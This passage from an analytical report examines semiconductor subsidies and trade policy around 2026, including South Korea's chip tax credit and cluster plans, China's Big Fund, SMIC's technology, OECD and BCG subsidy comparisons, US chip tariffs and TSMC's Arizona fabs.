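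The production tax credit covers only sales in Korea, which is a problem for Samsung and SK hynix because most HBM goes abroad to be packaged with AI processors, largely in Taiwan. By August, the government had not decided whether HBM would qualify at all. Chip and battery companies asked for credits on exports and for cash refunds in years without profits, but lawmakers left out both, according to 이데일리's *국산 전기차도 생산세액공제…종부세 ‘실거주 14억·비거주 12억’ 유지* (2026).

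The credit may also cause trade disputes. 서울신문's *등판 임박 '한국판 IRA'… 산업계 뜨거운 감자 된 이유는* (2026) reported concerns that it would break World Trade Organization rules. One possible reason is that the credit requires a minimum share of a company's production spending to be in Korea, and WTO rules forbid subsidies that favor domestic goods over imports.

### The second chip region

On June 29, 2026, President Lee Jae Myung's government announced a second chipmaking region in the southwest, far from the existing fabs around Seoul. SK Group, Samsung and the American packaging company Amkor plan to invest ₩896 trillion of their own money there, according to Wang (2026) in *South Korea's chip hub push, led by Samsung, SK, draws KRW896 trillion*. The government now also wants to speed up ₩1,600 trillion of planned company investment, as Wang (2026) reported in *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings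 by two years*. The two totals may include some of the same projects.

Samsung and SK hynix each pledged ₩400 trillion to build a combined four fabs in southwestern South Korea. That averages ₩200 trillion, or about $149 billion, per fab. TSMC's original budget for its second Kumamoto fab was less than a tenth of that, so the Korean figure presumably covers many years of expansion and new equipment. Companies can revise such pledges if demand weakens.

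The public cost will come mostly from infrastructure and lost tax revenue rather than grants, but it could still be very large. As a rough estimate, if half of the ₩800 trillion qualified for the investment credit at today's 20 percent rate, the state would give up ₩80 trillion over the life of the project. The August tax plan would multiply the rate by up to 1.5 outside the Seoul area, which could raise the cost to ₩120 trillion.

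In October the ruling party introduced a bill to give the region faster permits and more tax and financial incentives. It also included labor law exemptions, one of which would let some highly paid researchers work more than 52 hours a week. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions opposed the bill, and the party promised a second version without the exemptions, according to *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* (Jung, 2026).

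Lee has defended this larger role for the state. "We're past the point where we can simply leave things to companies," he told reporters in November (Yi, 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). But the government can't hurry the cluster, which it plans to put on the site of Gwangju Air Base, because the Korean military and the US Air Force still use the base.

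### How China's Big Fund works

China's Big Fund resembles an investment company more than a grant program. Fortune (2024) reported that the Ministry of Finance is the largest investor in the fund's third phase, and that other investors include state-owned banks and investment firms with ties to local governments. The fund buys minority stakes in chip companies, either directly or through smaller funds run by outside managers. It gets its money back only if the companies pay dividends or it can sell the shares.

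Other state investors also see a stake as a sign that Beijing supports a company, which makes it easier for the company to raise money from banks and local governments. Many local governments run chip funds. Shenzhen launched one worth 10 billion yuan in July 2026, and Wuhan has another, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company. Also in July, the state-backed insurer China Life announced a 5 billion yuan chip fund with a sister company, Feng (2026) reported in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds*.

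China's total spending is hard to count because it is spread across so many funds. The Congressional Research Service's 2023 figure of $322 billion is based mostly on plans and goals rather than money spent. It includes a $143 billion package that China was reportedly still preparing in December 2022 and $150 billion from an early announcement of what the state hoped to mobilize.

The Big Fund's own size is clearer:

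| Phase | Money raised | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | Build fabs and fill gaps across the industry |
| Second, 2019 | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | More fabs, plus suppliers at risk from US restrictions |
| Third, 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Equipment, materials, advanced packaging and AI chips |

The first phase of China's Big Fund put 60 to 70 percent of its money into chip manufacturing and only about 1 percent each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce (2025). It also helped Chinese companies expand abroad. With its support, JCET bought STATS ChipPAC of Singapore and became one of the world's three largest chip packaging companies, according to I-Connect007's *Chinese Government Continues 'Big Fund' to Support Key Semiconductor Sectors in China*.

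The second phase made its largest investment, $1.5 billion, in SMIC, China's biggest foundry. It also holds about 9 percent of CXMT, which makes the type of memory used in HBM. The first two phases together own about 23 percent of YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage.

### Corruption and failed projects

In 2022 China's anticorruption agency announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and several people at the company that managed the fund's investments. One of the fund's main partners, the state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, had borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

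The best-known failed fab was HSMC in Wuhan. Its founders promised 14 nm and then 7 nm chips and planned to spend about 128 billion yuan, but the company ran out of money in 2020 without producing any chips. HSMC was a project of the local government, not the Big Fund, and local officials wanted a chip industry so badly that they backed founders with little chipmaking experience.

Despite those failures, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC all grew into substantial chipmakers with the fund's support. An investor that backs many companies should expect to lose money on some, but a state fund has a harder time telling a reasonable risk from a favor to someone with good connections.

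### What the third phase has bought

The main public account of the third phase's strategy comes from the Chinese trade publication ijiwei. According to TrendForce's summary of it, *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), the fund has shifted its investments from fabs for older nodes to packaging, equipment and materials, and AI chips.

One of the fund's largest disclosed deals is a 450 million yuan investment in Piotech Jianke, which develops machines that bond chips on top of one another. HBM makers need such machines as their stacks grow taller. Piotech Jianke had revenue of only 1.1 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37 million yuan. The fund also took 18 percent of Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, a packaging company that joins several small chips into one unit. Its AI investments include YunSilicon, which makes networking chips, and TsingMicro, which designs processors that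 do some of their calculations inside memory.

The new direction is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Only two of the deals ijiwei described have a reported price, and these total 750 million yuan, about 0.2 percent of the third phase's capital. The fund may have made much larger investments without disclosing them, or it may still hold most of its money.

A much larger transaction in June 2026 made the Big Fund the third-largest shareholder in SMIC. Cao (2026) reported that SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion) to five investors, including the Big Fund, in exchange for the 49 percent of its Beijing subsidiary that it didn't already own. This was a share swap rather than a new subsidy, so SMIC received no new cash to build with. SMIC gained full ownership of an important fab, and the fund gained shares it can sell more easily because SMIC is publicly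 traded.

### Export controls and Chinese spending

China began this spending before the US export controls. It set up the Big Fund in 2014, while the United States put SMIC on its trade blacklist only in 2020 and imposed broad limits on chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The controls had more effect on what China buys than on its decision to spend. As long as Chinese fabs could import the best machines, spending 1 percent of the fund on equipment was a reasonable choice. Once Washington could cut off those machines, Chinese fabs were at risk wherever they relied on a tool that China couldn't make.

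The government's latest five-year plan for electronics, published in September 2026, reflects that concern. It gives top priority to progress across the whole chip supply chain and calls for "solving choke points," according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a Beijing research institute, named lithography machines, chip design software and high-end materials as the weakest areas.

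Export controls also give Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise struggle to win. A fab has little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine while it can buy from ASML, but once it can't, it has to help the Chinese supplier improve. Companies that can't buy Nvidia's best processors have the same reason to work with Chinese chip suppliers. The controls therefore slow China's chipmakers today while making Beijing's subsidies more effective, and nobody can yet say which effect will matter more in the long run.

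### What SMIC can make

SMIC's most advanced chips are in the 7 nm class or slightly better. Engineers who took apart a Huawei phone in 2023 found a 7 nm processor from SMIC. A Huawei phone released in late 2025 had a chip made with an improved version of that process, but the chip's transistors were still less densely packed than those in TSMC's 5 nm chips, which went into volume production in 2020.

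SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its newest nodes. It has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects. Yield, the share of chips that work, therefore matters a great deal, but SMIC doesn't publish it for the nodes it makes this way.

Chinese accounts are more optimistic. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article by Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times, quotes Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing. Xiang said in November that work on 14 nm and 7 nm chips was moving steadily and that the gap with the world's best was "no longer wide." He cited Chinese lithography machines as a sign of progress. But the new machine that China's leading lithography company showed that month was a "dry" model, which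 can't print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip.

Output of AI processors is even harder to establish. In June 2025 a US Commerce official told Congress that Huawei, SMIC's most important customer for AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. That estimate is old, and it came from the department that enforces the export controls. SMIC's latest results don't settle the matter. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the AI-related products it credited were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which data centers need in large numbers and fabs can make on older nodes.

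### Selling abroad or replacing imports

Samsung and SK hynix sell most of their chips abroad, so they have to match the best competitors on price and quality. SMIC earned 90.8 percent of its third-quarter revenue in China, where many customers want a domestic supplier even if its chips are worse. That demand helps SMIC fill its fabs, but it also makes strong sales weaker evidence that its technology is catching up.

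China's chip exports more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, to $341 billion, but customs officials count every chip that leaves the country, including memory from the large fabs that Samsung and SK hynix own there. The total also rises with memory prices, which have soared during the AI boom.

The two strategies are most likely to conflict in memory chips. CXMT and YMTC compete directly with the Korean companies, and buyers can switch suppliers more easily for memory than for processors because memory chips are standardized. The Big Fund can also wait longer for a return than most private shareholders would.

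Korea's bigger problem may be timing. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expects a severe chip shortage in 2027 that lasts until mid-2028 or later, after which the supply of AI memory could roughly match demand. Forecasts like this are often wrong, and Zhao has a commercial interest in predicting a shortage. But if he is right, the fabs planned for Korea's southwest, which can't be built until an air base moves, could open after the shortage that made them look attractive has ended.

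## Competition among allies and where AI chips will be made

If the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union are bidding against one another, some of their subsidies only raise chipmakers' profits. This is hard to check because nobody has a reliable count of what each government has paid.

### Why the totals don't match

In a widely used comparison, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the SIA estimate chipmaking subsidies from 2014 to 2023 at $142 billion in China, $55 billion in South Korea, $47 billion in the EU, $39 billion in the United States, $17.5 billion in Japan and $16 billion in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*.

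These figures count different kinds of money. The American $39 billion is the CHIPS Act's entire manufacturing budget, none of which the Commerce Department had paid out by the end of 2023. That figure excludes the Act's tax credit. The EU's $47 billion is roughly the dollar value of its €43 billion plan, most of which had to come from outside the EU's own budget.

Loans are also hard to count as subsidies. If a company borrows $1 billion from a state bank at 3 percent when a private bank would charge 5 percent, it saves $20 million a year. Counting the whole loan as a subsidy greatly exaggerates the help, and leaving it out ignores that saving.

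### What the OECD found

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, avoids some of these problems by starting with companies instead of government announcements. Its database covers 525 of the world's largest industrial firms from 2005 to 2024 (OECD 2026). For each firm, the OECD adds up grants, tax concessions and the savings on cheap loans.

The OECD's *Key trends in industrial subsidies*, published in June 2026, put total subsidies across 15 industries at $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3 percent of the firms' sales. Subsidies to chipmakers averaged just over 2 percent of sales worldwide, but in 2021 and 2022 they reached nearly 10 percent for chipmakers based in China. Chipmakers received more money in 2024 than in 2023, but their sales grew by 30 percent, so subsidies fell slightly as a share of sales.

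Across all 15 industries, firms based in the United States, Japan and South Korea get most of their government support through the tax system. European firms get more of theirs in grants, while Chinese firms get large amounts of both grants and cheap loans.

The OECD database has gaps that matter for chips. It doesn't yet count equity, so it misses any benefit that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers get from the Big Fund's share purchases. It also groups subsidies by where a company is based, regardless of which government paid them. Japan's money for TSMC's Kumamoto fab therefore counts as support for a Taiwanese company, and the totals can't show whether Japan is outbidding the United States. Many Chinese companies that used to list their grants individually now report only a total.

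Goldberg, Juhász and three other economists were less critical of China in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2026), finding that its support was comparable to other countries' after accounting for the size of its market. The disagreement arises partly because one approach divides subsidies by chipmakers' sales and the other by the size of the national market. A subsidy of $5 billion a year is 10 percent of sales if a country's chipmakers sell $50 billion of chips, but only 2 percent of the market if the country buys $250 billion of chips, most of them imported.

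The economists' evidence is also older. They inferred subsidies from unusually low production costs between 2004 and 2019, and checked the results against a policy database that omits much of China's financial support. The OECD's figures are therefore better evidence on recent Chinese subsidies, even though they exclude the Big Fund.

### The case against bidding

Suppose a fab would cost its owner $1 billion more in country A than in country B, and the fab is worth $5 billion to A and $3 billion to B. If B offers nothing, A can win the fab with a subsidy of just over $1 billion. If B is willing to offer up to $3 billion, A has to pay about $4 billion. The fab is built in A either way, but the company receives an extra $3 billion.

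If subsidies were banned, the company would choose B, even though the fab is worth $2 billion more to A and costs only $1 billion more to build there. An equal ceiling of $2 billion wouldn't fix this, because both countries could offer the maximum and B would still be cheaper. It would be better to let each country pay only the extra cost of building there, so that A could offer about $1 billion and B nothing. The EU's funding-gap limit is similar, but it doesn't bind the United States, Japan or South Korea.

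In December 2022 the United States and the EU agreed to share information about their chip subsidies, partly to avoid a subsidy race, and in April 2024 they extended the arrangement for three years. Sharing this information makes it harder for a company to exaggerate one side's offer when negotiating with the other. But the arrangement doesn't require either side to reduce its subsidies, and it doesn't include Japan or South Korea.

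The example also assumes that the company will build only one fab. If demand can fill several, A and B can each get one, and customers have another source of chips if a war or an earthquake closes one of them. Goldberg and colleagues add that chipmakers learn by producing. They estimated a learning rate of around 22 percent, which by the usual definition means costs fall by about a fifth each time total past output doubles. They also found that some of this learning spreads to other countries. They can't tell from their data how this happens, but they suspect it happens through shared customers, suppliers and engineers.

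One country's subsidy can make chips cheaper elsewhere too, but this depends on companies being willing and allowed to share what they know. If they aren't, unsubsidized competitors mostly lose business. The economists have not yet simulated a subsidy race, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

### What companies chose

TSMC has been building in Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden at the same time. Its first fabs in Japan and Germany are for older nodes than its Arizona fabs, and each has local customers. No ally lost one of these projects to another's higher offer, which suggests there was enough demand for all of them.

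Germany first promised Intel €6.8 billion for its project in Magdeburg, which was later canceled, and raised the offer to €9.9 billion after Intel asked for more. But Intel had also raised its planned investment from €17 billion to €30 billion, so the share of the cost Germany would cover fell from 40 percent to about a third.

Allies compete for chipmakers' engineers as well as their money, because a company that can afford several fabs may not have enough experienced engineers to open them all at once. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC was delaying its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, partly so that it could expand faster in the United States before possible tariffs. TSMC said its American plans would not affect its projects elsewhere. If the report was right, the threat of US tariffs helped delay an ally's fab without any additional US subsidy for TSMC.

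### Korean fabs in China

The guardrails on CHIPS money also limit expansion in China, where Samsung and SK hynix make a large share of their memory chips. Under Commerce's 2023 rule, a company that accepts an award can't expand an advanced fab there by more than 5 percent over ten years. The limit for older technology is 10 percent, with an exception for fabs that mainly serve the Chinese market. Commerce can take back the whole award if a company breaks the rule.

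South Korea asked Washington to double the 5 percent limit, but Commerce refused. The rule limits wafers and not the amount of memory on each one, so the companies can still increase a fab's memory output by moving it to a newer process, as long as they can get the machines.

Export controls make that difficult. Until the end of 2025, both Korean companies had standing permission to ship American equipment to their Chinese fabs. The US government then replaced that permission with approvals that last only a year.

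In 2026 Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, dropped plans to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory fabs in upstate New York, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). SK hynix had expected sales from an expanded fab in Dalian, China, to help pay for them, but Washington had not granted the export licenses. US officials wanted to limit chipmaking in China and increase it at home, but in this case the limits on China led to the loss of a large investment in the United States.

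### Tariffs on chips

Trump imposed the current US chip tariff, a 25 percent duty, in January 2026 under Section 232, a 1962 law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds after a Commerce Department investigation. The tariff covers only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory speed, and some products containing them, as Stan (2026) explained in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. It has seven exceptions, including one for chips going into American data centers.

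That exception covers most of what the AI industry buys. In the first half of 2026, the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units and collected almost no chip duty on them (Hsiao 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). If the full 25 percent duty had applied and imports had stayed the same, importers would have owed nearly $36 billion.

Commerce was due to review the exception by July 1 but had not published its report by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, estimated that ending the exception would cost the US economy $90 billion a year. Its members include companies that own data centers, so they have an interest in a high estimate. Even so, data centers would start paying the tariff immediately, while a new American fab would take years to supply them.

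Commerce Secretary Lutnick has said a broader tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. In early December the tariff was still only a threat, and Lee reported that Trump had warned companies without American factories that they could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry.

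The administration has also proposed duties of up to 25 percent on Korean goods under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. The US Trade Representative complained that two Korean companies control more than 70 percent of the world market for DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. But chips would be exempt from the new duties because Section 232 already covers them, according to 안 (2026) in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*. For now, the broader chip tariff is a greater threat to Samsung and SK hynix.

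### What the trade deals promise

US partners have negotiated limits on any future chip tariff in return for promises of investment. These are the terms that governments announced:

| Partner | Announced | Investment in the United States | Terms for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 2025 | $550 billion | No higher rate than other partners |
| EU | July 2025 | $600 billion expected from companies | Maximum of 15 percent |
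| South Korea | July 2025, details in November | $350 billion | No worse than a partner with at least as much chip trade |
| Taiwan | January 2026 | $250 billion from companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees | Duty-free quotas for companies building US fabs |

Taiwan's deal has the most direct effect on where companies build. While a Taiwanese company is building a US fab, it can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity duty-free. Once the fab is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company adding 20,000 wafers per month in Arizona could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers per month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterward. These quotas become more valuable as the tariff rises.

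South Korea's terms depend on what other countries get, and Taiwan is the obvious comparison. But a quota based on new American fabs could help Samsung and SK hynix much less than it helps TSMC, because they mostly export memory and plan less new wafer capacity in the United States.

The general tariff rates in these deals have changed since Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs lost their legal basis. In July 2026, for example, the administration set a 10 percent rate for Taiwan under Section 301, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026). The promises about chips concern Section 232, a separate law.

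### Where the newest fabs are

Taiwan still has the largest concentration of leading-edge fabs. The table also includes TSMC's first Arizona fab, which is one generation behind the leading edge. Chipmakers rarely publish the capacity of individual sites, so several of the figures are company targets or outside estimates.

| Site | Node | Production start | Wafers per month | HBM and advanced packaging |
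|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | 3 nm and 2 nm | 2022 and late 2025 | Analysts expected about 100,000 at 2 nm by the end of 2026 | Packaging in Taiwan; HBM mainly from South Korea |
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm, then 3 nm | Late 2024; 3 nm planned for 2027 | About 20,000 in the original plan for the first fab | Packaging planned on site |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, roughly 2 nm class | Late 2025 | About 40,000 when full | Packaging in New Mexico; no HBM |
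| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Target of 2026 | Not published | Neither nearby |
| Samsung, South Korea | 3 nm and 2 nm | 2022 and late 2025 | Not published | Both in South Korea |
| TSMC, Kumamoto | 3 nm | December 2028 | 6,000 at first | Packaging expansion planned; Micron plans HBM in Hiroshima |
| Rapidus, Chitose | 2 nm | Fiscal 2027 | About 25,000 planned | Pilot packaging line; no HBM |

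South Korea can do every step at home, from making processors and HBM to final packaging, but it struggles to find customers because most AI chip designers prefer TSMC for their processors. American fabs have customers but cannot complete every step domestically. When Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors from Arizona in October 2025, it still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

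SK hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package HBM and plans to start mass production in the second half of 2029, according to Lee. The plant will bring one missing step to the United States, but SK hynix can still make the memory wafers in South Korea.

Taiwan also limits how quickly TSMC can move its best technology abroad. In late 2025 Taiwanese officials described the policy as "N-2," meaning overseas fabs must stay two generations behind the newest process in Taiwan. TSMC can therefore send older generations to Arizona only as it introduces new ones at home.

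On December 4, 2026, TSMC began building its fifth fab in Arizona. Trump said it would be the first facility to make 1.4 nm chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). That would be hard to reconcile with Taiwan's policy, and TSMC had planned to start 1.4 nm production in Taiwan in 2028. The Arizona fab could still be the first in the United States to make 1.4 nm chips.

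Reports differ on the size of TSMC's investment. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive had announced another $100 billion, for a potential total of $365 billion. But *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (Focal News, 2026) reported that TSMC had confirmed the total was still $265 billion. The lower figure is safer to use until the company publishes a revised plan.

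### How much could move by 2032

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (BCG and SIA, 2024) forecasts that the US will have 28 percent of advanced processor capacity in 2032. Taiwan's share would fall from 69 percent in 2022 to 47 percent, and South Korea's from 31 to 9 percent. Europe would have 6 percent and Japan 5 percent. The US share of capacity for all types of chips would rise much less, from 10 to 14 percent.

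Parts of the forecast are already out of date. Europe's share made more sense when Intel still planned to build in Magdeburg, and TSMC has greatly expanded its American plans since 2024. In 2025 TSMC said that about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and newer nodes would eventually be in Arizona. That is close to the 28 percent forecast, but it covers only one company's newest nodes.

Trump expects a much faster shift. In July 2026 he predicted that 40 to 60 percent of chipmaking would be in the United States by the end of his term in January 2029, according to TechNews' *川普再提台灣，稱卸任前 40% 至 60% 晶片製造落腳美國* (2026). Construction times make that very unlikely. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to production. At the same pace, the fab it began this month would start production in mid-2030.

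TSMC plans between six and more than ten fabs for advanced processors in Arizona, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). This wide range leaves the company room to build fewer if demand weakens.

### What is moving the fabs

The timing of TSMC's investments in Arizona helps separate the possible causes. TSMC announced its first fab there in May 2020, more than two years before the CHIPS Act became law. It budgeted $12 billion and expected government support. By April 2024, when it reached preliminary terms for its grant, the plan had grown to $65 billion. In March 2025, with Trump threatening tariffs but offering no new grant, TSMC added $100 billion. By December 2026, after another expansion in July, the total was $265 billion.

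The grant can't have caused most of that growth, since it now covers only about 2.5 percent of the planned investment. The tax credit matters much more, because it grows with every fab TSMC adds and can offset much of the extra cost of building in the United States.

Demand best explains why TSMC is building so many fabs. In January 2026 it planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, about eight times its entire US grant, and it could pay for this because AI companies were buying all the advanced chips it could make. But strong demand would also justify more fabs in Taiwan, where costs are lower. Customers' worries about relying on one island explain part of the move to Arizona, and subsidies and tariffs probably explain much of the rest.

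Tariffs are the hardest cause to judge because the existing duty barely affects AI chips. They influence companies mainly through fear of what Trump will do next. Threatening tariffs costs the Treasury nothing, but a company can respond by announcing a project and deciding later how much to build. Solidigm, for example, abandoned its New York fabs despite the tariff threats.

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab less than four weeks before the CHIPS tax credit's December 31 cutoff. The timing may be a coincidence, but waiting until January could have cost TSMC billions of dollars.
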